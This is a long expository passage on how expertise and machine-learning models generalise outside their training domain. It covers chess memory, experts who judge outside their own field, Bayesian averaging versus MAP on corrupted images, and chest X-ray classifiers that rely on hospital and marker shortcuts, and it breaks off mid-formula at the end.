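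In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon tested the memory of a master, a good club player and a beginner by showing them chess positions for five seconds. With about 25 pieces from the middle of a real game, the master correctly replaced about 16 at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players could place only a few. They concluded that masters have ordinary memories but know thousands of small groups of pieces, which they called chunks, that recur in real games. This lets a master remember a castled king as one chunk, while a beginner has to remember five separate pieces.

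The experiment with one master, one club player and one beginner had too few players to detect a small difference on random boards, yet textbooks repeated for decades that experts have no advantage on them. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996), Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed later experiments and found that stronger players generally keep some advantage, though a much smaller one than on real positions. Giovanni Sala and Gobet extended the comparison to other fields in 2017 and found a correlation of about 0.4 between expertise and memory for random material across the studies they combined.

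The correction fits the theory of chunks better than the original result did. A random board still contains a few familiar groups by chance, and a player who knows more groups will recognise more of them. Shuffling the pieces takes the master mostly, but not entirely, outside her training domain, and she keeps an advantage in proportion to the familiar groups that remain.

Experts seldom face pure noise, so a less drastic change of material is more relevant to most of them. In a 2009 study, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet gave strong players who specialised in different openings positions from their own opening and from one they did not play. The players remembered and solved positions from their own opening about as well as players one standard deviation stronger in general skill. They looked further ahead along fewer lines in familiar positions and tried more alternatives in unfamiliar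 ones. The rules and pieces were the same in both openings, so general chess skill carried over. But a player's rating, which averages over all her games, would have been too low for her own opening and too high for the other.

### Experts who judge outside their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne defines trespassers as people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they are not. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for peace and then told the public that large doses of vitamin C would prevent colds. In 2013, Harri Hemilä and Elizabeth Chalker reviewed 29 trials with more than 11,000 participants and found that regular vitamin C did not make colds less frequent in the general population, though it shortened adults' colds by about 8%.

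Ballantyne argues that answering a question well takes both the relevant evidence and the skill to interpret it. Experts from other fields usually lack at least one of these, and often both. Someone who knows this about herself has a reason to doubt her own judgement, however convincing it seems to her, and should lower her confidence or withhold judgement unless she has a good answer to the doubt. Ballantyne adds that trespassers are badly placed to notice what they lack, because noticing it takes some of the same knowledge. He does not think that everybody should stay within their own field, since many important questions, such as how to respond to an epidemic, belong to several fields, and anyone who tries to answer them alone will have to trespass.

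Some skills and knowledge do transfer to other fields. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two nuclear chemists proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Many palaeontologists resented the intrusion. But the main evidence was the amount of iridium in a thin layer of clay, and measuring such tiny amounts was work for nuclear chemists. Near the Italian town of Gubbio, the clay contained about 30 times the normal level. Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett reported in 1988 that graduate training in psychology and in medicine greatly improved students' statistical reasoning, including about everyday problems far from their courses, while training in chemistry did not.

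Ballantyne accepts that skills can transfer, but thinks that an expert needs evidence that hers have done so in the case at hand. That is a reasonable demand, and Bayes' rule shows why her reputation can't meet it. Suppose an expert has answered 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly in her own field. On one hypothesis her skill is general and she will be right 90% of the time in the new field as well. On the other it is local, and in the new field she will do no better than a coin. Both hypotheses give her 90 successes the same probability, so the successes do not change the odds between them. If the odds were 3 to 1 that the skill is local, the chance that her next answer in the new field is right is

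1/4 × 0.9 + 3/4 × 0.5 = 0.6

She may well feel 90% sure of that answer, since that is how sure she has learned to be.

The odds of 3 to 1 depend on what is supposed to transfer. A statistician who says that a trial with 12 patients is too small to detect a modest effect is using a fact about samples that holds whatever the disease. Pauling knew as much as anyone about the structure of molecules, but that knowledge could not settle whether vitamin C prevents colds, which depends on what happens in people who take it. Norton's view of induction suggests the same test for experts as for the metals and waxes of the second section, which is to look for the particular fact that connects the old cases to the new one. General cleverness is not such a fact, since the opening specialists were just as clever in the opening they did not specialise in.

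In some fields, specialists' judgements are little better than outsiders'. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Those forecasting within their specialism did hardly any better than those forecasting outside it. Kahneman and Klein's first condition explains this result. Specialists have had little to learn from where cues don't predict outcomes, so it is right to be less confident in both groups.

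If the new field has regularities, a few questions with known answers can be better evidence of an outsider's skill there than a long career elsewhere. Suppose the expert above gets nine out of ten such questions right. That result is about 40 times more likely if her skill is general than if it is local. The odds go from 3 to 1 against general skill to about 13 to 1 in favour, and the chance that her next answer is right rises from 60% to about 87%. The same check makes sense for anyone about to rely on a human mentor in a situation that may also be new to the mentor. When there are no questions with known answers, or no time to ask them, the estimate stays at 60%, and a patient facing a serious decision should usually get a second opinion from somebody who has treated the disease.

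## Bayesian image classifiers on corrupted pictures

In 2021, researchers found that image classifiers that keep their whole posterior were often less safe on unfamiliar pictures than classifiers that settle on one hypothesis. This is surprising because averaging over hypotheses can help a Bayesian learner by taking into account possibilities it would otherwise ignore. For the spring at five kilograms, the wide spread of the averaged forecast was a useful warning.

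### One set of weights or many

A neural network classifier turns the brightness of an image's pixels into a probability for each class. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies each pixel's brightness by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The usual function, called ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier ones. Each setting of the weights is a hypothesis, because it determines the probabilities the network gives for any image.

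A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior over the weights, usually a separate normal distribution with mean zero for each one. Its forecast for the class y of a new image x, after data D, is the average over all settings w:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a useful network, so researchers draw a sample of settings from the posterior and average the predictions those settings produce. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws this sample accurately but very slowly.

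The usual alternative is to keep only the weight setting with the highest posterior density, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. It maximises log p(D | w) + log p(w). With a normal prior, the second term penalises the sum of the squared weights, so MAP fits the data while keeping the weights small. Most ordinary neural network training does roughly this.

### Clean images and corrupted ones

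*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches using small networks trained on either 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) or 50,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). It tested the networks on new images from the same collections, both clean and corrupted by noise, blur, fog and other effects. Each Bayesian average used 90 networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and the whole project took roughly 1,600 hours of graphics-processor time.

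Their most striking figures come from a companion study of a larger network. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the Bayesian average beat MAP by over five percentage points. On the most heavily pixelated versions, it classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for MAP. The new study found similar gaps for a small network trained on digits:

| Test images | MAP | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% |
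| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% |

They also tested the digit classifiers on photographs of house numbers, cropped and converted to grey. With convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, the Bayesian average scored almost 20 points below MAP. With fully connected networks, in which every first-layer neuron has a weight for every pixel, all the methods scored about the same. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified photographs from another collection, the Bayesian average scored higher than MAP. So averaging does not always do worse than MAP outside the training domain, but a good score on clean images did not predict when it would.

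Limited sampling probably doesn't explain most of the failure, although 90 networks from a single run could miss much of the posterior. Going from 100 samples to 1,200 raised the accuracy on brightened digits only from 22.3% to 23.4%. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports a similar result from a narrower test, a single regression example in which combining ten runs from different starting points was not considerably better than using one run.

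Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good forecast should not be very uncertain about these images, because a person can still recognise them easily. This is their reply to a more serious defence of averaging, which holds that a learner outside its domain should be unsure and that accuracy is the wrong measure. They also scored the probabilities themselves, and on average across the corruptions of CIFAR-10, the Bayesian average was better calibrated than MAP and gave the right answers more probability. But it was worse than MAP on both measures for the strongest pixelation and one kind of noise.

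### Pixels that are always black

In the handwritten digits, the pixels in the corners are black in every training image, which means that their value is zero. A weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero. The lemma at the centre of the 2021 paper describes what happens to that weight. Let v be the weight from the pixel to some neuron, and let R stand for all the other weights. If the prior treats v as independent of R, then

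p(R, v | D) = p(R | D) × p(v)

so the posterior for v is the same as its prior. The proof is short:

1. In the neuron's sum, v appears only in the product of v and the pixel's value, which is zero for every training image.
2. The network's forecasts for the training images therefore depend only on R, and so does the likelihood: p(D | R, v) = p(D | R).
3. The prior is p(R) × p(v), by assumption.
4. The posterior is proportional to p(D | R) × p(R) × p(v), and the data have changed only the part that involves R.

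Any two values of v have a likelihood ratio of 1, as green and grue did for every emerald seen before t.

Noise in a test image makes the corner pixels bright, and each sampled network multiplies that brightness by weights drawn at random from the prior. Suppose 64 such pixels take random values with a standard deviation of 3 and each weight's prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, both as in the digit experiments. Each neuron's sum then gains a random term with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 3 × √64 = 2.4, which is enough to switch many neurons on or off.

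Always-black pixels are the simplest case. If two pixels always have the same brightness in training, the data constrain the sum of their weights but leave the difference at its prior. More generally, any linear relation that all the training images satisfy leaves a corresponding combination of weights at its prior. A convolutional network has no weights specific to one corner of the image, but a linear relation that holds in every small patch of every image has the same effect on its filters.

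To test the explanation, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to the digits only along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The Bayesian average lost much of its accuracy, while MAP was hardly affected. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two methods were about equally robust. This is good evidence for the explanation, because a general weakness of averaging would have appeared in both tests.

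### A forecast with two inputs

A model with two inputs shows the role of ReLU. In training, x₁ varies and x₂ is always 0. The data fix the first weight at 2 but leave the second weight, w₂, at its prior, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner must then predict the output for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3.

In the linear model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the forecast is 2 + 3w₂, with mean 2 and standard deviation 3. The positive and negative values of w₂ cancel on average, so the newly active input x₂ widens the forecast without changing its mean. MAP sets w₂ to 0 and also predicts 2, but leaves out the uncertainty about w₂.

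If a ReLU follows, the output is max(0, 2 + 3w₂). About 25% of the draws of w₂ make the sum negative, and the function turns all of those sums into zero. Nothing limits the large positive sums in the same way, so the mean rises to

2 × Φ(2/3) + 3 × φ(2/3) = 2.45

where Φ is the cumulative probability and φ the density of the standard normal distribution. The shift grows with x₂:

| x₂ | MAP, either model | Bayesian mean, linear | Standard deviation, linear | Bayesian mean after ReLU |
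|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 5.07 |

In a deep network, the next layer takes these shifted outputs as its inputs. Izmailov and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, when the new input is large enough, each sampled network's preferred class depends only on that network's weights. The digit in the middle of the image then has no effect on the preferred class, and averaging over many such networks cannot restore its influence.

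The Bayesian calculation itself is correct. If the true w₂ were 1, the right answer at x₂ = 3 would be 5, which is within the linear Bayesian forecast of 2 ± 3, whereas MAP predicts 2 with no error bar. The problem with the digits seems to be the prior, under which a corner pixel is as likely to matter as one in the middle of the image, contrary to what anyone who reads handwritten numbers believes.

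### Why the single best fit escapes

MAP uses the weights at the peak of the posterior. An unused weight's posterior is the same as its prior, and a normal prior with mean zero peaks at zero. MAP therefore sets the corner pixel's weight to zero, so the pixel has no effect on the prediction, however bright it becomes. Ignoring corner pixels is correct, but this comes from an inductive bias that happens to suit the problem, not from evidence in the training images.

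MAP's choice of zero also depends on how the modeller expresses the weight. *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a prior is not invariant under reparametrisation. Suppose a programmer stores u = e^w₂ instead of w₂ and converts the prior so that every range of w₂ keeps its probability. The density of u peaks at e^(−1), where w₂ is −1. MAP would now choose −1 for the unused weight, and the linear forecast at x₂ = 3 would fall from 2 to −1. The Bayesian forecast would still be 2 ± 3.

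Without the penalty on large weights, ordinary training leaves an unused weight at its starting value, because changing it does not improve the fit. Izmailov and colleagues found that removing the penalty did little harm on most corruptions, since standard software starts the weights close to zero. When they started the weights at larger random values, the networks became less robust to most corruptions.

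In one experiment, MAP's bias was worse than that of Bayesian averaging. The training digits were altered so that ten pixels perfectly indicated the correct label, and the networks were then tested on images without this clue. A convolutional MAP network classified 48.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 64.3% for the Bayesian average. The digit's shape and the ten pixels explained the training labels equally well, and averaging presumably kept more of the hypotheses that used the shape.

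### Two kinds of repair

Since training doesn't change the prior for unused weights, Izmailov and colleagues suggested choosing it more carefully. Their main proposal gives the first-layer weights a normal prior with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tiny positive number. Along a direction in which the training inputs have variance σ², the weights have prior variance ασ² + ε. If the inputs never vary along a direction, the prior variance there is just ε, so the sampled weights stay close to zero in that direction.

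On noisy digits, the covariance prior raised the accuracy of a convolutional Bayesian average from 32.7% to 58.3%. It did little for brightness or fog, which shift all the pixels together. If every pixel gains an amount c, a filter's output changes by c times the sum of its weights, and a large negative change can make the ReLU return zero everywhere. A second prior, which pulls that sum towards zero, helped greatly with brightness and fog but not with Gaussian noise. Neither prior works for every corruption. On photographs with altered contrast, the average with the covariance prior still did worse than MAP, and that prior gave no real help with the ten misleading pixels. The paper also describes digits written on patterned wallpaper, where a prior based on variance would favour the wallpaper if its pattern varied more than the digits.

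The covariance prior works by giving the Bayesian learner the same bias as MAP. If ε is 0.0001 in the two-input model, w₂ has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the linear forecast at x₂ = 3 narrows from 2 ± 3 to 2 ± 0.03. If x₂ does affect the output, that forecast is wrong and its error bar is too small.

In the standard model, seeing a new input without its answer leaves the posterior over the weights unchanged. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) let the prior depend on the new input, so that the forecast becomes less certain when the input is far from the training data in a way that could affect the answer. In one of their examples, a feature stays constant throughout training, so the data cannot separate its coefficient from the model's constant term. When the feature takes a new value, the learner should allow for a wide range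 of coefficients.

The method was more accurate than three competing methods in all six image experiments. But in the tests on corrupted photographs, 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images were corrupted. The method also resamples the training set to prepare for change. The results therefore concern a shift in how often certain inputs occur, and are weaker evidence about inputs that were absent from training.

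The better repair depends on the input. Noise in the corner of a scanned digit is irrelevant, so a prior concentrated near zero is sensible. A blood test that came back normal for every patient in the training data may be very important for the first patient whose result is abnormal, so the wide forecast is better in that case. The training inputs do not contain the facts about digits or blood needed to choose between the repairs, which are the kind of facts Norton recommends using.

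### When disagreement among networks misleads

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of perhaps ten networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, which takes less computation than Bayesian averaging. In the 2021 experiments, ensembles did better than Bayesian averages on most corruptions. Each network is approximately a MAP solution, so its unused weights are small and noise in the corners of an image does it little harm.

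Many users also use disagreement among the members to measure epistemic uncertainty. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) compare the members to doctors. Several doctors may all say they cannot tell what is wrong, or they may give confident diagnoses that contradict each other. The average forecast can be the same in both cases, but only the contradiction suggests that somebody lacks knowledge another person might have.

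Young proves two theorems about when this reading fails. The first concerns networks trained on many simulated problems to turn a data set directly into a forecast. It assumes that exactly one forecasting rule has the lowest expected loss, that the networks are flexible enough to represent it, and that training converges to it. Every network then learns the same rule, so any continuous measure of disagreement that is zero for identical forecasts must shrink to zero. The epistemic uncertainty, however, is a property of the problem and does not change with training.

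Young tested this on the version of the hidden-bit problem in which labels in the region the learner never samples match the bit 90% of the time. If each network in an ensemble committed to one value of the bit, with equal numbers choosing each value, half would forecast 10% and half 90%. Their disagreement, measured as mutual information, would be log 2 minus the entropy of a 90% forecast, or 0.368, which is the correct value. But the best single forecast is 50%, and all the trained networks approached it. In ensembles of eight, the measured disagreement was 0.231 early in training and 0.00035 at the end. The 50% forecast was correct, but the near-zero disagreement wrongly implied that almost all the uncertainty was due to chance.

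The second theorem concerns linear models with more weights than training examples and no penalty on large weights. The argument goes as follows:

1. Each member starts from random weights with standard deviation α.
2. Training changes the weights only along directions in which the training inputs lie.
3. In all other directions, the weights stay where they started.
4. For a new input, let r be the length of the part that lies in those other directions. The variance of the members' forecasts is then α²r².

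For a Bayesian learner whose prior has standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ²r². The ensemble's variance is therefore off by a factor of (α/τ)², and α is a setting the programmer chose for other reasons. In the two-input model, r is 3 when x₂ = 3, so with τ = 1 the correct standard deviation is 3, but an ensemble with α = 0.1 gives 0.3. Adding the usual penalty would pull w₂ to zero in every member, and the members would then agree completely about x₂. Small unused weights protect an ensemble from corner noise, but they also remove the disagreement that would warn us that a new input might matter.

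These theorems cover idealised cases, and practical ensembles fall somewhere between them. Disagreement can still be useful. In the second theorem, it is proportional to the correct uncertainty, so it ranks inputs in the right order even if α is badly chosen. That ranking may be enough for a user who wants to choose ten images to check by hand.

Heiss and colleagues point out that an ensemble's diversity depends on the learning rate, the penalty on weights, the starting values and other settings that people usually choose without thinking about diversity. They address this problem of scale by tuning two constants on held-out data. One adjusts each member's confidence, and the other multiplies the distance between the members' scores and their mean. On text classification, this improved a standard score for probabilities by up to 15% over existing calibration methods. But multiplication cannot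 restore disagreement that has vanished, as in Young's first theorem, and a second constant tuned on held-out data from the training domain may be the wrong size elsewhere.

### Averaging in more recent tests

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support averaging more than the 2021 results did, at least in its approximate forms. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on a formula from fluid dynamics, both inside and outside the range of the training data. A Gaussian process was the most accurate. Outside that range, deep ensembles were nearly as accurate and assigned the best probabilities in both tests, with much less computation.

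*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison on rodent sleep recordings. The researchers trained two kinds of network on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice to label each four-second stretch as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They then tested MAP and nine approximate Bayesian methods on new mice of the same sort and on five other groups, which included mice with narcolepsy, mice from other laboratories, and rats.

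On the ordinary mice, the best method raised one network's macro F1, a score that gives equal weight to the three states, from 89.7 to 91.9 out of 100. On the five unfamiliar groups, it raised the average from 76.0 to 82.5. The other network gained less on the unfamiliar groups, rising from 77.1 to 79.7. Softening MAP's probabilities by a constant factor barely improved them, so the benefit did not come just from lower confidence. Methods that combined separately trained networks did best overall.

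This does not overturn the 2021 finding, because none of the nine methods was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Most of them either start from a MAP solution or average several, so they probably keep the small unused weights of those solutions. That agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' explanation of why approximate methods had done well. The unfamiliar groups were also small, with four to 28 recordings each.

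Sørensen and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty was useful for deciding which stretches to leave to a human scorer. They ranked the stretches by uncertainty and averaged the error rate on those the classifier kept, over every possible cut-off. On the unfamiliar groups, the best method reduced this average from 5.4% to 2.6% for one network, and a deep ensemble reduced it from 5.5% to 3.6% for the other. Averaging predictions did not make the classifiers consistently better at identifying stretches on which two human scorers disagreed. A laboratory receiving recordings from a new supplier would still do well to train ten networks and have a person score the most uncertain stretches, if it has about ten times the computing power available.

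## Chest X-ray classifiers in new hospitals

Most medical imaging classifiers are single networks. Training produces one of many settings of the weights that fit the training images about equally well, and the developers then test that network on held-out images from the same hospitals. The test doesn't cover the different scanners, staff and patients at a hospital that later buys the classifier.

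### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays to measure how well a pneumonia classifier works in new hospitals. The images came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' reports also counted pneumonia when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

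The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC). An AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | New images, same source | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | – | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

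The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their mixed images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's images separately. This is probably because knowing which hospital an image came from helps predict pneumonia in the mixed set. About 92% of the pneumonia images in that set come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others come from NIH. A simple rule could ignore the X-rays and rank every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Given a random pair of images, one with pneumonia and one without, this rule ranks the pneumonia image higher with probability 0.92 × 0.80, or about 0.74. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and random guessing orders half of those correctly. The total is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for this rule.

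A network can easily identify which hospital an image comes from. When Zech and colleagues trained one to do so, it recognised 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network could also identify the hospital without it. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

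Even within Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 images came from a ward patient or an emergency patient. Pneumonia was more common among the ward patients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

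To check whether the classifiers use such clues, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
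| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the classifier did at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the scores there are uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction. Still, this pattern is expected if the classifiers were using the hospital as a clue, and it is hard to explain otherwise, because the sets differed in nothing else that the researchers controlled.

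The network trained on all the data from both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, the highest of the three scores there. Pooling the data did not obviously harm it, but a buyer in Indiana who expected 0.931 would have been misled. The networks' probabilities transferred worse than their rankings. For each point that the NIH network's forecast rose, the actual frequency of pneumonia at Mount Sinai rose by about ten points. For each point that the Mount Sinai network's forecast rose, the actual frequency at NIH rose by a twentieth of a point.

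### COVID-19 and the source of the image

The first COVID-19 classifiers had a more extreme version of this problem, because their developers often took all the positive images from one collection and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a data set by combining 112,120 NIH images, none of which showed COVID-19, with 408 images from an online collection that volunteers had gathered largely from figures in scientific articles. They built a second data set from a single region of Spain, with 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive images from several.

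Networks trained on the first data set had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from it and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images had an AUC of 0.995 on new Spanish images and 0.70 on the first data set. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the first group lost about half of its advantage over guessing when tested on the other data set, and the second group lost about 60%. Images from one region were not safer, as DeGrave and colleagues had expected them to be.

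In an interview with the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek calls this arrangement worst-case confounding. Anything that distinguishes the two collections also predicts the diagnosis perfectly. The data here can favour the wrong hypothesis, whereas green and grue fit the emeralds equally well. Suppose one rule uses the lungs and gives the correct label a probability of 90% on each image, since some infected patients have lungs that look normal. Another rule uses the marker in the corner and gives the correct label a probability of 99%. After 100 images, the likelihood ratio is (0.99/0.90)^100, or almost 14,000 to 1, in favour of the marker. To prefer the lung rule despite this evidence, a learner needs a strong prior against markers, which ordinary training doesn't supply.

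The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had a similar gap, so the size of the network did not explain it. The two data sets may have defined COVID-19 differently, since the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and many of the published figures had probably been chosen because they showed visible disease. But the performance of the Spanish-trained networks still fell from 0.973 to 0.74 when only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive.

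They then used three methods to find out what the classifiers relied on. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted side markers, arrows, image edges and the diaphragm. Next, they trained generative networks to alter negative images until they resembled positive ones, and the reverse. On the altered images, the classifiers' AUC fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. But the generative networks had changed the lungs as well as the markers and borders, so this test could not show which change mattered.

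DeGrave and colleagues edited images by hand to test what the classifier relied on. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image, the predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%, and the predicted odds for the positive patient fell from about 22,000 to 1 to 79 to 1. Moving the shoulders of another negative patient to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the predicted probability from one in 76,000 to one in 119. Each change was larger than nearly all of those produced by 1,000 random patches of the same size. The examples are few, but together with the maps they make a convincing case that the classifier relied on side markers and shoulder position.

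The X-ray studies demonstrate such shortcuts with images and code that anybody can download. People often illustrate the problem with a story about an army's neural network that seemed to detect tanks but had learned to recognize the weather, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of this story and could not trace it to an experiment.

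A test in another hospital does not catch every shortcut. Zech and colleagues point out that many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest tube, the treatment for it. A classifier that detects the tube could do well in hospitals everywhere, yet miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues similarly found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both data sets, so a classifier could learn a difference in infection rates between men and women and apply it in a new hospital without detecting any disease. They thought that clinical use of these COVID-19 classifiers was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors had laboratory tests.

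### How far the gap has closed

Some COVID-19 classifiers did transfer. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task Using Chest X-ray* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the hospital system that supplied the training images, and 0.81, 0.82 and 0.79 on three outside data sets. At a fixed threshold, it detected 51% of infections in the original hospital system and 45% to 52% in the outside data sets. An AUC of 0.82 is much lower than 0.99, but it is probably closer to what a chest X-ray can reveal about COVID-19.

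The difference seems to come mainly from the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether sharpness or contrast alone could predict the label. They could in COVIDx, an early public data set made by computer scientists, but not in three data sets curated by medical professionals. It is also reasonable to be suspicious of a classifier that appears to outperform doctors. In *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning*, networks outperformed radiologists on images from the networks' own training data sets, and the networks that did best on each data set were those that had trained on it.

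Newer work includes large models pretrained on enormous collections of ordinary pictures and then trained on X-rays. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* compared several starting points, including DINOv3, a model that Meta trained without labels. After the networks were trained on X-rays from one American collection, their AUC was only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points lower on two other collections than on the corresponding internal tests, a much smaller gap than in 2018 or 2020. The new pretraining is probably not the reason, because a network that started from ImageNet, a much older collection of labelled photographs, had the smallest loss.

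A classifier's accuracy can also fall sharply in a new hospital when its AUC falls only slightly. *NeuroPlast* describes a small network trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou, China. On images from Qatar and Bangladesh, its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. It still found 99.4% of the pneumonia cases, but it wrongly flagged about 41% of the healthy patients. Its AUC there was still 0.949 because AUC measures only the order of the scores. If a new scanner raises every patient's score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but many healthy patients cross the threshold.

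Classifiers for other kinds of medical image show the same range of results. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies of CT and MRI classifiers, several of which lost only a few points on external data. A classifier for multiple sclerosis fell from 0.95 to 0.933 when its developers had added artificially varied images to the training set, but scored only 0.836 on external data when they had not. The skin cancer classifier in the *NeuroPlast* study had a much larger drop, from detecting 45% of melanomas in images from Vienna to 19% in images from Barcelona. So the gap between internal and external performance has narrowed a good deal for ranking chest X-rays from large clinical collections, but much less reliably for decisions at a fixed threshold.

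### Same instructions, different networks

Two developers who follow the same instructions get different networks, because a random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the images. DeGrave told Physics World that published instructions could therefore produce "a whole range of models", so he and Janizek examined hundreds of them (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*).

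In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The held-out data then give no reason to prefer one of these predictors, and the random seed determines which one training returns. To expose the differences between them, the researchers used stress tests, sets of inputs that each probe one particular kind of change.

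In one of their medical examples, they trained ten networks to identify diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using the same data and design and varying only the random seed. The networks' scores were nearly equal on ordinary held-out photographs but varied much more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training. Another ten networks, trained to identify skin conditions, were also close in overall accuracy but differed more on particular skin types.

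Over five runs of the COVID-19 networks, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.006 within the training domain and 0.04 on the Spanish images. For the networks trained in Spain, it was 0.003 within the training domain and 0.05 outside it. These runs are weaker evidence than those of the retina networks, because each used a different random division of the images as well as a different seed, and because scores near 1 have little room to vary.

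Haußmann and colleagues count this variation between runs as epistemic uncertainty and note that averaging several runs reduces it. But averaging can't remove a mistake that every run makes. If all ten networks rely on the side marker because the data favour it by 14,000 to 1, their average relies on it too. A stress test can expose a shared mistake, but only if someone thought to test the relevant change.

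### Why the classifier stays confident

A single network's prediction leaves out the uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Suppose a patient's lungs look infected, but the X-ray has the kind of marker found in the healthy collection. The lung rule gives a 90% probability of COVID-19, and the marker rule gives 1%. A learner that considered the two rules equally likely would predict about 45%, and the gap between the two rules' predictions would show its uncertainty. A network that has learned only the marker rule predicts 1%, with no indication that the lung rule would give 90%.

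A network's confidence can become extreme far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that if almost any input to a network built from ReLU functions is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the probability the network gives to one of the classes approaches 1. The proof assumes that no two classes' scores ever have exactly the same slope.

The idea is easiest to see with a single input x and two classes. A ReLU network's score is a chain of straight segments. It has finitely many corners, so after the last corner the score continues for ever as a straight line, a + bx. The network turns this score into a probability with

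p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bx))

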